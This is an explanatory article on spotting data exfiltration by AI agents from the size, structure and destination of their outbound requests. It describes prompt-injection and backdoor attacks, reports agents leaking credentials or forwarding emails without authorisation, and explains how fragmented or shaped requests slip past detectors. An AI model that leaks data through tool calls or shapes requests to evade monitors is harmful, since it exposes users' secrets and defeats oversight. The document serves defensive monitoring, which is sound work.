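# Detecting data exfiltration by AI agents from the size, structure and destination of their requests

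## How an AI agent can send data out, and what an unusual request looks like

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out by calling tools and web services. For example, a customer-support agent reads a customer's message, looks up the order and writes the outcome into a ticket system. Most of these actions send a request to a server, and any such request can carry data. Sending data to a party not authorised to have it is data exfiltration. *Exfiltration* (2025), a glossary entry from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), follows NIST, the US standards institute, in defining it as the "unauthorized transfer of information from a system".

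One defence is to record what an agent normally sends, called the baseline, and flag whatever departs from it. This is anomaly detection, which needs no description of any particular attack. The approach comes from ordinary network security. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a general catalogue of safeguards, lists several techniques against exfiltration, including traffic profile analysis (looking for departures from the expected volume and types of traffic), strict adherence to protocol formats, and data loss prevention tools. Anomaly detection is harder with agents because a language model writes each request afresh from the text in its context, instead of filling in the same template every time as an ordinary program does. Even harmless traffic therefore varies a good deal.

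### The parts of a web request

RFC Editor's *HTTP Semantics*, the standard for web traffic, divides a message into control data, headers, content and optional trailers after the content. In a request, the control data consist of a method (what the sender wants the server to do), a target and a protocol version. The headers add further details as name-and-value pairs, including Host, which names the server. The content, which most engineers call the request body or payload, follows the headers and carries the data being sent.

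A support agent that closes a ticket might send this:

```
POST /tickets/update HTTP/1.1
Host: tickets.example
Content-Type: application/json

{
  "ticket_id": "48213",
  "status": "resolved",
  "comment": "Duplicate charge refunded. Customer confirmed by email."
}
```

The target in the first line and the Host header together make up the address. The body is in JSON, a text format that pairs field names with values. A schema defines the names, types and allowed values of the fields a request may contain. The schema here has three fields. The ticket_id is a short string of digits and the status is one of a few fixed words, so neither can carry much other data. The comment is free text and can hold almost anything.

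A detector that measures only the body of a request will miss some very simple leaks, because an agent can also send data in the address or the headers. For example, the agent can put a password in the parameters after the question mark in an address and send a request with no body. The HTTP standard sets no limit on the length of a header field, and it requires a proxy (a server that passes traffic along) to forward header fields it does not recognise, unless someone has configured the proxy to block them.

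### Where exfiltration by an agent begins

The best-known cause of exfiltration is an instruction hidden in content that the agent reads. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) explains that this works because language models follow instructions in text and cannot reliably tell an operator's instruction from one that a stranger has placed in a web page or an email. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection. The "trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Anyone who can get text in front of an agent with all three can make it leak its owner's data.

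A support agent plausibly has all three: it can look up customer records, it reads messages from strangers, and it writes to a ticket service. If customers can read the comments on their own tickets, an attacker can collect stolen data there without a server of their own. The secrets at risk may include the agent's own keys. Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, point out that agents often hold passwords and access tokens in the same context window (the text the model takes in at one time) as retrieved web pages and emails.

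A compromised tool or model can leak data without any hostile message from outside. MITRE's *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, covers legitimate tools that an adversary triggers through prompt injection as well as tools that are themselves malicious. It also covers poisoned tools that alter the inputs and destination of a separate, legitimate tool that the victim is using normally. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) studies backdoored models, which someone has tampered with so that they leak user data through their tool calls. Its experiments used synthetic data in a sandbox, so they show what such a model could do but not how common such models are. The paper recommends verifying where a fine-tuned model came from, looking for sequences in which the agent reads its session memory and then makes an outbound request, and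 inspecting or restricting outgoing traffic. Controls on outgoing traffic matter because a filter on incoming messages does little against a fault in the model's weights or the tool's code.

An agent can also exfiltrate data on its own, by taking an action nobody authorised. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes a case with no attacker. A quality assurance engineer asked a coding assistant to examine some proposed software changes, and the project's instructions pointed the assistant to an access token in a configuration file. The same file held production passwords, a token for an internal human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service. The assistant read the whole file in 10 sessions over three weeks, and each time it sent the contents to an external AI service. When it worked in a fresh copy of the project without the file, it retrieved all of the computer's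 environment variables instead, which exposed more credentials. The account is a single anecdote from NordLayer, a security vendor that sells a monitoring product. A baseline built from those three weeks would have included the leak as normal behaviour.

Other cases come from the AI companies. *OpenAIs KI-Agent versucht, Mails an Dritte weiterzuleiten* (2026), a German press report, describes an OpenAI agent in training that tried to forward emails to third parties when its task was only to create a document. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* describes access rather than exfiltration. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) covers incidents involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them critical, but did not discover or disclose them until months later.

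The cause of an exfiltration makes little difference to a detector that works on traffic. NIST's control covers both intentional and unintentional exfiltration, and a request that carries customer records to the wrong place has the same size, fields and address whether a hidden instruction, a backdoor or a misjudgement produced it. An alert therefore does not show which of these was the cause. In IT Brew's *Telling the difference between an attacker and an internal AI agent*, Jon Baker of the security firm AttackIQ says that an outsider working through an agent might not look very different from the organisation's own agent pushing against its guardrails. He advises looking for behaviour outside the norm, and then at what happened before and after it.

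### Why the agent's visible text shows nothing

An agent's output is either text for the user to read or a tool call, a structured instruction that the software around the model turns into a request. The user usually doesn't see tool calls. Exfiltration tends to go through them because they are the agent's connection to the outside.

Exfiltration also tends to go through a call that the agent has permission to make. MITRE describes sensitive information being encoded in a tool's input parameters and sent as part of a seemingly legitimate action, such as sending an email, editing a document or updating a customer record. The usual permissions control which tools an agent may call, but rarely what it may write in the arguments. If a support agent copies another customer's address into a ticket comment, it has made an ordinary, permitted update, and it can truthfully tell the user, "I have updated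 your ticket."

A filter on an agent's reply does not check the data the agent sends out through tool calls. Even when the data is in the reply, Chauhan and Revankar note that encoding, paraphrase or slow leakage over many turns can defeat such a filter. Their study does not cover credentials in structured tool-call arguments, though they call tool-call streams an important extension.

### *Silent Egress*: counting leaks at the network

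*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from researchers at eBay, used network traffic to measure how often an agent leaks data while its text looks harmless. The researchers ran a collection server to stand in for the attacker and counted a leak when a request from the agent arrived there, whatever the agent had told the user.

The agent ran on one small open model, qwen2.5:7b, on local hardware. In every run the user asked it to summarise a web page, and the page contained a hidden instruction to send data from the agent's context to the collection server. The researchers varied where in the page the instruction appeared (four places), whether the agent reached the page directly or through redirects, and whether the agent was told to send the data in one request or in four fragments. They ran each of the 16 configurations 30 times, for a total of 480 runs.

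In 423 of 480 test runs (88.1%), at least one request reached the collection server. The agent's final text was harmless in about 402 of those 423 runs (95.0%), so a reviewer who read only that text would have caught about one leak in twenty. In 120 control runs with ordinary pages, the agent never contacted the collection server.

| Condition | Runs | Runs with a request to the collection server |
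|---|---|---|
| Data in one request | 240 | 238 (99.2%) |
| Data in four fragments | 240 | 185 (77.1%) |
| All runs with a hidden instruction | 480 | 423 (88.1%) |
| Ordinary pages (control) | 120 | 0 |

The first two rows come from adding up the paper's results for each configuration. Splitting the data made the attack less reliable, since the small model had more steps to get wrong. It also made each request less conspicuous. The share of runs in which the first outbound request contained sensitive data, by the researchers' test, fell from 96.7% to 26.3%. Lan and colleagues give a worked example with a four-character fragment, which they say can pass for harmless telemetry when someone inspects it alone.

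The 88.1% is not an estimate for agents in use. The researchers helped the attacker by putting the secrets directly into the context, giving the model a minimal system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and spelling out the format for tool calls. But they also used simple, undisguised instructions, which is why they call their success rates a lower bound. Nobody has measured whether the helpful setup raised the rates more than the simple instructions lowered them. The researchers also suggest that more capable models may be more vulnerable because they follow instructions better, but they tested only one model. The 95.0% seems more likely to hold for other agents, because it depends on the request and the reply being separate outputs, as they are in most agents.

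The zero in the control runs confirms that the hidden instructions caused the leaks, but it is of very little use for predicting how many false alarms an operator should expect from an agent that sends thousands of legitimate requests a day. Lan and colleagues present it as a false positive rate, which is the share of harmless requests that a detector flags. But an agent summarising an ordinary page had no reason to contact the collection server, and probably no way of knowing its address.

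A smaller experiment tested each defence in 30 runs, using a single configuration in which the undefended agent leaked every time. A stricter system prompt reduced leaks to 66.7% of runs. Marking outside content as untrusted had no effect on its own, and combining the two measures reduced leaks to 56.7%. A list of permitted domains stopped every leak, although the agent attempted one in all 30 runs. This result was almost guaranteed, because the researchers chose a collection domain that was plainly off the list, but it shows that a check outside the model works even when the model has already complied with the attacker.

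Two filters on the content of requests also cut leaks to zero, but those figures are hard to use because the recorded attempts fell too, to 23.3% of runs under a keyword filter and to none under a filter for random-looking strings. The description of the filters doesn't explain why checking a finished request would make the model try less often.

### The support agent and the three tests

An agent at work sends far more legitimate traffic than the sandboxed agent in *Silent Egress*, which had almost none. For example, a hypothetical support agent makes 2,000 calls a day to a ticket service. Each request body holds the ticket_id, status and comment fields shown earlier. The bodies have a mean size of 620 bytes and a standard deviation (a measure of spread around the mean) of 180 bytes. The request printed earlier is shorter than most to save space. Nearly all of the variation in size comes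 from the comment. The bodies total about 1.24 million bytes a day.

Three tests compare a new request with this baseline:

- **Size:** is the request much larger or smaller than those the agent normally sends to this service?
- **Structure:** do its fields, with their types and values, fit the schema and the agent's usual way of filling it in?
- **Destination:** does the agent normally send data to this server, and to this account on it?

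Suppose the agent pastes 300 customer records of 100 bytes each into one comment. The body grows by 30,000 bytes, to about fifty times its usual size. The size test would flag this request, but a simple check of field names and addresses would miss it because the fields and server are the usual ones. If the agent put the records into a new field called "attachment", the structure test would flag the request too, and if it sent them to an unfamiliar server, the destination test would as well. A single 40-character password in an ordinary comment adds less than a quarter of one standard deviation to the body size and may well pass all three tests. This method therefore has difficulty detecting shaped requests, which are deliberately made to resemble normal traffic.

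Signature-based data loss prevention (DLP) searches outgoing content for known patterns or known sensitive documents, so someone has to first describe what must not leave. The three tests need only a description of what normally leaves. They can therefore flag a secret that nobody thought to list, but they also flag harmless requests that are unusual.

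## Capturing the agent's traffic and building the baseline

The size, structure and destination tests require a record of the agent's past requests. The operator has to choose where to capture requests and what to record about each one, then decide which requests to group together as normal traffic.

### Where an operator can read the requests

The amount an agent appears to send depends on where its traffic is measured. *Characterizing AI Service Traffic for 6G* (Bouazizi, 2026) reports measurements of a personal assistant agent from a study for a mobile standards body. For each turn, the program that gave the agent its task sent 144 bytes over a local control channel, or 3,817 bytes counting packet headers and other network overhead. The agent then sent about 176,000 bytes over the internet, because its requests to the language model included the accumulated context, the system prompt and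 the definitions of its tools. A baseline built from the control channel would be useless for judging the agent's internet requests.

An operator can read requests in five places:

| Place | Size | Fields | Destination | Traffic that bypasses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-call layer | Length of the arguments | Names and values | The tool, and the server if an argument names it | Connections that a tool or script opens itself |
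| API or model gateway | Full body | Names and values | The service behind the gateway | Calls to any other service |
| Egress proxy that decrypts | Full request | Names and values | Server, path and often the account | Tool servers with another route out, and transfers between outside servers |
| The agent's machine | Depends on the software, often none | Usually none | Address, sometimes the server name | Agents in virtual machines or containers |
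| Network, still encrypted | Approximate, from packet sizes | None | Address, sometimes the server name | Traffic that stays on one machine or uses another network |

At the tool-call layer, the software around the model records each call as the model makes it. The coding agents Claude Code and Codex do this by default. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) uses these agents' session logs, which hold the type, raw arguments and time of every tool call. This layer is the easiest place to connect a request with the task behind it. However, the logged call can differ from the request that leaves the machine. If the call runs a script, the log holds the command but not necessarily the bytes that the script sends. A poisoned tool of the kind in MITRE's catalogue can also change the destination after the call is logged.

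A gateway is a server that receives the requests for a particular service and passes them on. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) describes one placed between an agent and its model. A forwarding proxy logged the metadata of every model request, and a wrapper around each agent process redirected its model traffic to the proxy, so each request could be tied to one agent. The operator can also see tool calls at a model gateway, because the model's replies contain them. But when the agent then calls a tool, such as a ticket service, that request doesn't go through the model gateway. To read what the agent sent, the operator needs another gateway in front of the ticket service or a proxy that covers all of the agent's traffic.

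An egress proxy is a server that all outgoing traffic must pass through, so the operator can read, log or block it. To read encrypted requests, the proxy ends the agent's encrypted connection and opens a second one to the destination server, so the agent's machine must trust the proxy's certificate. *Egress Control for AI Agents*, a practitioner's guide, recommends blocking every other route out of the agent's network, because an agent that can run code can open its own connections. The guide also warns about tool servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. These servers often run as separate processes or on separate hosts and make their own outbound connections. Unless the operator also sends that traffic through the proxy, the agent can pass data to a tool server that then forwards it unobserved.

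Even a well-placed proxy misses transfers between outside servers. In *ANT*, a dataset of agent traffic, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that web searches in Claude Code produced mostly traffic to the model provider, because the agent leaves the searching to the provider. Fetching a page, by contrast, produced a lookup of the site's name and a download from it. A secret placed in a search query would therefore leave inside an ordinary model exchange, and the operator's proxy would never handle the connection from the provider to the search engine. Cloud databases create a similar gap, because a short command can make a database copy its contents to storage elsewhere without the data passing through the agent. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* lists detectors that use the database's audit logs to find such copies.

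Software on the agent's own machine can identify which program opened a connection and which user ran it. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, built a Windows tool to find agents that employees run without approval. It reads the running processes, the open connections and the cache of recently looked-up server names. It doesn't read content, so it can help with the destination test but not with the size or structure tests. Many providers share their addresses with unrelated sites through content-delivery networks, and the tool could attribute a connection to such a provider only for the one to five minutes that the server's name stayed in the cache. The tool detected an intermittently running agent in about one in three scans, and it missed agents inside a Linux environment on the same computer. Continuous logging would probably catch more short-lived agents, but Canale and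 Soulis didn't test it.

Their experiment also shows that detection depends heavily on knowing the destination. On one workstation, they ran synthetic agents alongside "behavioural twins", programs that behave identically but talk to a non-AI service. Two rules that looked only at processes and the presence of connections flagged every twin, while the full tool, which also identified the remote service, flagged none. The test was small, but the same reasoning applies to exfiltration. If an agent sends a normal-looking update to a stranger's account, a detector that ignores the account can't distinguish it from a legitimate update.

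Some monitoring on the agent's machine doesn't keep the history an operator needs to build a baseline. Google Cloud's service, for example, runs a watcher process alongside the agent. The watcher can take up to a minute to start, and it discards the data it collects unless it finds an incident. This protects privacy and may be enough to catch known attack tools.

For the support agent, the best arrangement is a decrypting egress proxy combined with the tool-call log. The proxy records each request's actual size, fields and destination, and the log records the task and the tool. The mean body size of 620 bytes is for decrypted bodies, measured at the proxy. Comparing the two records also reveals requests with no matching tool call, which may come from a script or a compromised tool.

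### What encrypted traffic still reveals

Operators who cannot decrypt traffic, or choose not to, can still see the size, timing and direction of packets. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) found that timing and volume alone were enough to distinguish different agent behaviours. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) used 247 traffic features to identify which of ten tasks a group of cooperating agents was carrying out, with a balanced accuracy of about 85% to 86%. Without any features based on packet size or volume, accuracy fell to 54.0% for one arrangement of the agents and 58.7% for another, compared with 10% for guessing.

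Packet sizes can even reveal text. Canale and Soulis cite earlier work that reconstructed 27% of an assistant's responses from encrypted traffic and inferred the topic of 53%. That attack worked because assistants stream their answers a few characters at a time, so each packet's size reveals the length of a small piece of text. A tool request is normally sent all at once, so its packet sizes reveal little more than its total length.

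Recognising a task is also much easier than recognising misuse within it. Li and colleagues recorded the encrypted traffic of 3,114 agent runs and tested 13 existing traffic-analysis methods on it. All 13 reached at least 90% accuracy in separating harmful runs from harmless ones, but 189 of the 209 test runs were harmless, so a method that flagged nothing would have scored 90.4%. Seven of the 13 found fewer than half of the harmful runs. Four methods caught almost every attempt to break into a web application, which involves a lot of unusual network activity. The same four missed every run in which the agent wrote malicious code or tried to evade a sandbox, because those runs looked like ordinary programming.

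The better methods did well, and one found 85% of the harmful runs while flagging about 1% of the harmless ones. But the test set had only 20 harmful runs, so each one changes the detection rate by five percentage points. The researchers also withheld network addresses, which an operator would have. None of the harmful tasks was designed to test exfiltration, so the results are at best suggestive about detecting it. They do fit the expectation that an attack is detectable in encrypted traffic if it changes the pattern of communication, but not if it changes only the content.

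The support agent's comment with 300 pasted customer records would stand out even under encryption, because 30,000 extra bytes fill about twenty more packets. The 40-character password would not stand out, and the structure test would be impossible. The destination test would be weaker, because the network address might belong to a content-delivery network, the Encrypted Client Hello extension can hide the server's name, and the account on the server is always hidden. Encrypted capture is therefore most useful for detecting traffic that has bypassed the proxy.

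### What to log for each request

The baseline needs one record per request. For a typical call by the support agent, it might look like this:

| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 09:14:07 | Daily pattern and totals over a period |
| Agent identity | support-agent, version 12 | Choosing the right profile |
| Task | job 7731, started by a customer message | Grouping the requests of one job |
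| Tool | update_ticket | Choosing the right profile |
| Destination | tickets.example, /tickets/update | Destination test |
| Account | support-team | Telling the company's account from a stranger's on the same server |
| Method | POST | Separating updates from lookups |
| Body size | 620 bytes | Size test |
| Field names | ticket_id (5 characters), status (8), comment (553) | Structure test |
| Reply size | 210 bytes | Separating sending from fetching |

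The version number covers the model, the system prompt and the tools together. Recording the length of each field helps because a body of normal size can still contain an unusually long status field. Recording the reply size helps because the ratio of bytes sent to bytes received differs greatly between kinds of work. Across the AI services that Bouazizi describes, it varied by more than six orders of magnitude. If a tool that normally fetches large replies starts sending large bodies instead, its use has changed, even if its total traffic has not. *Egress Control for AI Agents* also recommends recording whether the proxy allowed the request and which rule it applied.

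The record leaves out the body itself because a full log would be a second copy of every customer detail the agent has sent. *Egress Control for AI Agents* notes that such a log usually has weaker access controls than the systems the data came from. The bodies would be easy to store, since the support agent's come to only 1.24 million bytes a day. The parameters in an address can also hold secrets, so recording the server, the path and the length of the parameters is safer than recording the full address.

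The guide suggests logging a hash of the body (a short fingerprint computed from its content) along with its size. A hash shows whether the agent has sent the same body twice, but it can't show that two bodies are similar, because changing one character changes the whole hash. If a body has only a few possible values, someone with the log can hash each one to find the match, unless the operator computes the hashes with a secret key.

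Zhu and colleagues faced the same problem when they published their coding traces. They removed the text of user messages and of tool inputs and outputs, but kept the character counts, times and token counts (a token is a word or part of a word). They also replaced user and project names with stable pseudonyms. The remaining data is enough for a size baseline, but it isn't fully anonymous. Bouazizi warns that traffic patterns in shared captures can identify things that the labels conceal.

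Once the proxy discards a request's body, an analyst who receives an alert a week later can't find out what the request contained, and nobody can compute new measurements from it. The proxy therefore has to calculate everything the detector will need, including any estimate of how much of the body is new, before discarding it. The guide proposes storing full bodies only for requests that the proxy blocks or during an investigation that someone has deliberately started. During the training period, an operator might also keep encrypted bodies for a few days and give one or two people access, so that they can inspect the traffic before it becomes the baseline.

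### One profile for each agent, tool and endpoint

The baseline should have a separate profile for each combination of agent, tool and endpoint, because a request that is normal for one combination can be very unusual for another. From here on, "endpoint" means an address on a service that accepts one kind of request, such as /tickets/update, rather than a user's machine.

Suppose that the support agent also sends 2,000 requests a day to its language model, with a mean body size of 200,000 bytes and a standard deviation of 60,000. That is roughly the scale of the traffic in Bouazizi's study. If the operator pools these requests with the 2,000 ticket updates, the mean is about 100,300 bytes. The pooled variance is the average of the two variances plus the square of half the distance between the two means:

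(180² + 60,000²) / 2 + (199,380 / 2)² ≈ 11.74 billion

The standard deviation is the square root of this, or about 108,300 bytes. The ticket update containing 300 customer records has a body of 30,620 bytes, which is 0.6 standard deviations below the mean in the pooled baseline but 167 standard deviations above the mean in a profile of ticket updates alone.

Pooling also weakens the other tests. If one profile covers several endpoints, a field that belongs to one of them looks normal on all of them. If it covers several agents, a server that only the billing agent uses becomes an acceptable destination for the support agent. Agents also differ in pace. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) compared six web agents and found that Claude sent requests quickly and consistently across repeated trials, while Gemini sent them slowly but at even intervals. The paper attributes such differences more to the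 design of the system around the model than to the type of agent, so two agents built on the same model may need separate profiles.

Dividing the traffic further, such as by whether a user started the task, can be useful. In *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure*, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) analysed 11.7 million model requests over two weeks on a production platform for general-purpose agents. Requests in user-started tasks had a median input of 52,000 tokens, compared with 27,400 for tasks that started automatically. User-started tasks followed the working day, while automatic ones were spread more evenly around the clock. A burst of requests at 3 a.m. might therefore be routine for a scheduled job but unusual for an agent that answers customers.

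Dividing the baseline into more profiles leaves fewer requests in each. *Effective Anomaly Detection with Scarce Training Data* (Robertson, Maggi and colleagues, 2010), a study of attacks on websites, describes a detector that built a profile for every parameter on every path of every web application. Each profile combined several models, covering the permitted values, the normal range of numbers, the length of text, the frequency of characters and the structure of the string. For an agent, a sensible compromise is to keep one profile for each combination of agent, tool and endpoint, hold statistics for each field inside it, and split by time of day or type of task only where the logged requests clearly differ.

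### Why agent traffic is hard to profile

The support agent's ticket updates vary unusually little in size. If their sizes followed a bell curve, only one in a hundred would exceed about 1,040 bytes, or 1.7 times the mean. The sizes in published traces of real agents have far longer tails.

Zhu and colleagues collected about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code or Codex between September 2025 and June 2026. For Claude Code, the median new input at each step was 857 tokens, but one step in a hundred exceeded 232,206 tokens, about 270 times the median. Part of this tail comes from old conversation that the provider reprocessed after its stored copy expired. Output length is a closer guide to the size of a tool request, because the model's output includes the arguments of its tool calls. Claude Code's output had a median of 252 tokens and a 99th percentile of 6,571, or 26 times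 the median. For Codex's output, the 99th percentile was 19 times the median. These counts include the model's reasoning, which isn't sent in the request, so the tail for tool requests alone could be shorter or longer.

A few sessions can also dominate the record. On the platform that Zheng and colleagues studied, the median session contained two requests, while the busiest 5% of sessions produced 56.1% of all requests. If a baseline counts every request equally, it mostly describes those heavy sessions, and an operator could mistake a single long and unusual job for the agent's typical behavior. Counting every session equally instead makes the baseline mostly describe very short sessions.

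Test traffic is a poor substitute for the agent's real traffic. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) compared a typical agent workload with a public trace and with traffic from four benchmarks. The workload's median input was 50,000 to 100,000 tokens, and its median output was 200 to 500. All four benchmarks had inputs in the workload's range, but one produced shorter outputs, another had a long tail of large outputs, and a third concentrated its inputs at the high end. No single benchmark reproduced the whole workload, so an operator who trains a detector on a test suite before launch should expect many false alarms from the agent's real work.

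Tools that can do many things are also hard to profile. In the Claude Code sessions, three of the 54 tools accounted for more than 80% of the calls, and the most common tool ran commands on the computer. A command tool's profile has to cover anything a command can do, including sending data to any server, whereas the ticket tool's profile covers one narrow activity. The operator can learn almost nothing about what is normal from the command tool's name, and has to rely on the endpoints that the proxy records.

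Finally, an agent's traffic changes when the agent itself changes. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) defines an agent workload by four factors, which include the mix of requests, the available tools and the choice of model. The developers in Zhu and colleagues' study used 23 models in less than a year. Even the provider's token counting changed between versions of Codex. Most of the model's previous output counted as stored text with GPT-5.4 but as new input with GPT-5.5. A size baseline built on new input tokens could therefore have shifted suddenly even if the developers' work stayed the same. Measuring body size in bytes at the proxy avoids this problem.

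### Endpoints with little traffic

Most endpoints receive few requests, which makes it hard to learn what is normal for them. Robertson and colleagues observed this in about three months of traffic to 823 web applications, which included more than 58 million requests. They give the example of a blog that receives 500,000 requests a day, with 475,000 going to its articles and 100 to its password-change page. They also argue that rarely used parts of an application probably contain more than their share of security flaws, because developers test them less.

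They use stability to decide when a profile has enough data. The software takes regular snapshots of each model in the profile and compares them. A model counts as stable once the changes between snapshots shrink steadily and fall below a set limit, and the profile counts as stable once all its models are. In their data this took about a thousand requests, which is as many ticket updates as the support agent sends in half a day.

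Stable numbers aren't enough, because half a day of traffic includes no weekend, end-of-month billing or product recall. A training period of at least a few full weeks is safer, even if the numbers settle much sooner.

If the agent also changes customers' delivery addresses through an endpoint it uses three times a day, collecting a thousand requests would take eleven months. Robertson and colleagues solved this problem by borrowing profiles from similar parameters. They noticed that parameters of the same type, such as dates or short pieces of text, tend to have similar profiles even on unrelated websites. They first built a library of well-trained profiles and kept versions of each one trained on only a few requests. When a new parameter had only a few requests, the software found the poorly trained profile in the library that was most similar to the new parameter's profile, then used its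 well-trained counterpart.

They tested this on 220 other web applications, adding 100,000 attacks to the recorded traffic. With 64 requests per parameter and a borrowed profile, the detector found more than 91% of the attacks and flagged fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. Fully trained profiles flagged about 0.1%. With a single request and no borrowing, the detector found 67.5% of attacks and flagged around 5% of harmless requests. The rise from 67.5% to more than 91% overstates the benefit of borrowing, because the number of requests also rose from 1 to 64. The results still suggest that a few dozen requests can be enough to choose a useful profile. The address-change endpoint would receive that many in about three weeks.

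The detection rates will not carry over to exfiltration, because the attacks were mostly pieces of code inserted where a website expected a name or a number. Such code has an unusual length and unusual characters, but a customer's address in a ticket comment has neither. The idea of borrowing sizes and character patterns from similar fields does carry over, for example by using the ticket comments as a first model for another free-text field. But a new destination needs approval from a person, however familiar its requests look, because frequent writes to one server are no evidence that the agent should write to another.

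### Harmful traffic in the training period

A leak in the training data raises the detector's limit, so the detector can miss later leaks. Suppose the operator trains it on one day of 2,000 ticket updates, and one of them is the comment with 300 customer records. The mean body size rises only from 620 to 635 bytes, but the standard deviation rises from 180 to about 694. If the limit is three standard deviations above the mean, the detector would have flagged any body over 1,160 bytes without the leak. It now allows bodies of up to about 2,720 bytes, which leaves room for 15 or more customer records in an average comment. A longer training period reduces this effect. Over 14 days, the same request would raise the standard deviation to about 254.

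Robertson and colleagues used Snort, a program that recognises known attacks, to filter part of their training data. They also describe an earlier method, which trains many small models on separate slices of the data and combines their votes on which requests are abnormal. The voting method works well when an attack appears in only a few slices. It would probably have failed in the case that TechRadar reported, where the leak recurred for three weeks, because most slices would have contained the leak and the models trained on them would have classified it as normal.

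To find a leak that happens regularly, someone has to look at the content. Before accepting a baseline, the operator can search the training traffic for known secrets and customer identifiers, and read the largest requests, those with the rarest field combinations and a random sample of the rest. Someone should be able to explain why the agent uses each destination. *Egress Control for AI Agents* recommends running the proxy in log-only mode, building the list of permitted destinations from the results, and keeping that list with the agent's code so that someone reviews each addition. The review matters more than the logging, because a list built automatically from observed traffic also permits any destination an attacker reached during logging.

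### Relearning after a change

A new model can change an agent's traffic even when nothing is wrong. Suppose the support agent moves to a model that writes longer comments, and the mean body size grows from 620 to 800 bytes. The average request is now only one standard deviation above the old mean, so few requests look odd individually. But the mean over a day of 2,000 requests would normally vary by only about 4 bytes, so a rise of 180 stands out clearly. If the operator keeps the old profile, it will flag more harmless long comments, but if the profile adapts to whatever arrives, an attacker can shift it slowly.

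Relearning is safer when it follows a known change and covers only the part of the profile that the change affects. A new model justifies relearning request sizes and how the agent fills in free text, but it gives the agent no reason to contact a new server. A new version of the ticket tool may add a field, which the operator can add to the profile from the tool's documentation instead of waiting for it to appear in the traffic. In both cases, the operator can keep using the old profile for destinations while collecting data for the new one.

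During this period, the detector can score each request against both profiles. The new profile should learn only from requests that passed the other tests or that an analyst has approved. It should take over only once it is stable and covers at least a full working week. On the platform in Zheng and colleagues' study, requests on weekday nights fell to 17.6% of the daytime level, so a profile trained from Monday morning to Monday evening would contain very little night traffic. The operator should also keep the previous profile for comparison, in case the new version is later found to be the source of a leak.

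Some changes arrive without notice, for example when an outside company updates a tool server. These typically affect many requests at once, whereas a one-off leak affects a few. An analyst can treat that difference as evidence but not proof, because a compromised tool could add stolen data to every request it sends. If the traffic shifts and the operator can't find a matching update, the detector should raise an alert and not relearn from the new traffic until someone has found the cause.

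Lists of known destinations also go out of date. Canale and Soulis report that an earlier version of their catalogue lacked one of the address ranges that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, uses for its service, and still marked another range as unverified after they had checked it. An operator therefore has to review the list regularly, even when the agent hasn't changed, to add new servers and remove those the agent no longer uses.

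## Flagging requests by size

Once the ticket updates have their own profile, the detector can compare the length of each new request body with those it has recorded. It needs a rule that turns a length into a score, and a cut-off score for raising an alert. The rule determines how many customer records an agent can add to an update unnoticed, and how many harmless updates an analyst has to check.

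### The Chebyshev length score

Kruegel and Vigna (2003), in *Anomaly Detection of Web-based Attacks*, score the length of the values that visitors submit to a website, as one of several checks in their detector. The score comes from Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how many values can lie far from the mean. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. If a share p of all requests lies at least a distance t away, those requests alone contribute at least p × t² to the variance, so p can't be larger than the variance divided by t². Kruegel and Vigna set t to the distance between the new length and the mean:

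score = variance / (length − mean)²

The variance of the ticket updates is 180², or 32,400. A body of 9,800 bytes is 9,180 bytes above the mean, so its score is 32,400 / 9,180², or about 0.0004. This means at most about four in 10,000 normal requests could be that far from the mean. A body of 1,100 bytes scores 32,400 / 480², or about 0.14. A body less than one standard deviation from the mean scores above 1, which puts no limit on how common such requests are.

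The inequality holds for any distribution with a finite variance, but the bound is loose because it is so general. If the sizes followed a bell curve, about 0.4% of updates would exceed 1,100 bytes, far below the score's upper bound of 14%. Kruegel and Vigna call the bound "very weak" but accept it because the detector then flags only obvious outliers and raises fewer false alarms. The detector is also less sensitive to moderate leaks. If it raises an alert only for scores below 0.01, a body has to exceed 2,420 bytes to trigger one, so an average update can carry 18 extra customer records without an alert.

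The score is one divided by the square of the number of standard deviations from the mean. It therefore ranks long requests in the same order as the number of standard deviations would, and a score of 0.11 corresponds to three standard deviations. The method is tolerant of long requests because it treats the score as a literal bound on the rate of false alarms. To guarantee that at most 1% of harmless requests trigger an alert, whatever the shape of the distribution, an operator must set the cut-off ten standard deviations from the mean.

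*A multi-model approach to the detection of web-based attacks* (Kruegel, Vigna and Robertson, 2005) describes a later version of the detector that ignores values shorter than the mean. This changes almost nothing for ticket updates, because a body can be at most 620 bytes below the mean, and even without the change a body that short scores at least 0.08. Kruegel and colleagues also point out that padding can't hide a long input, since extra length only lowers the score. However, an attacker can replace the usual text with stolen data. Five customer records fit into a ticket comment of average length, and no rule based on length will detect them.

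Both versions score each field separately, which helps detect small secrets. Suppose the status field has a mean length of 8 characters and a standard deviation of 2. A 40-character password in that field scores 4 / 32², or 0.004. If a field's length never varies, its variance is zero and any other length scores zero. The ticket_id field would then set off an alert on every request once ticket numbers passed 99,999. Setting a small minimum variance avoids this.

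### Cut-offs for a long-tailed distribution

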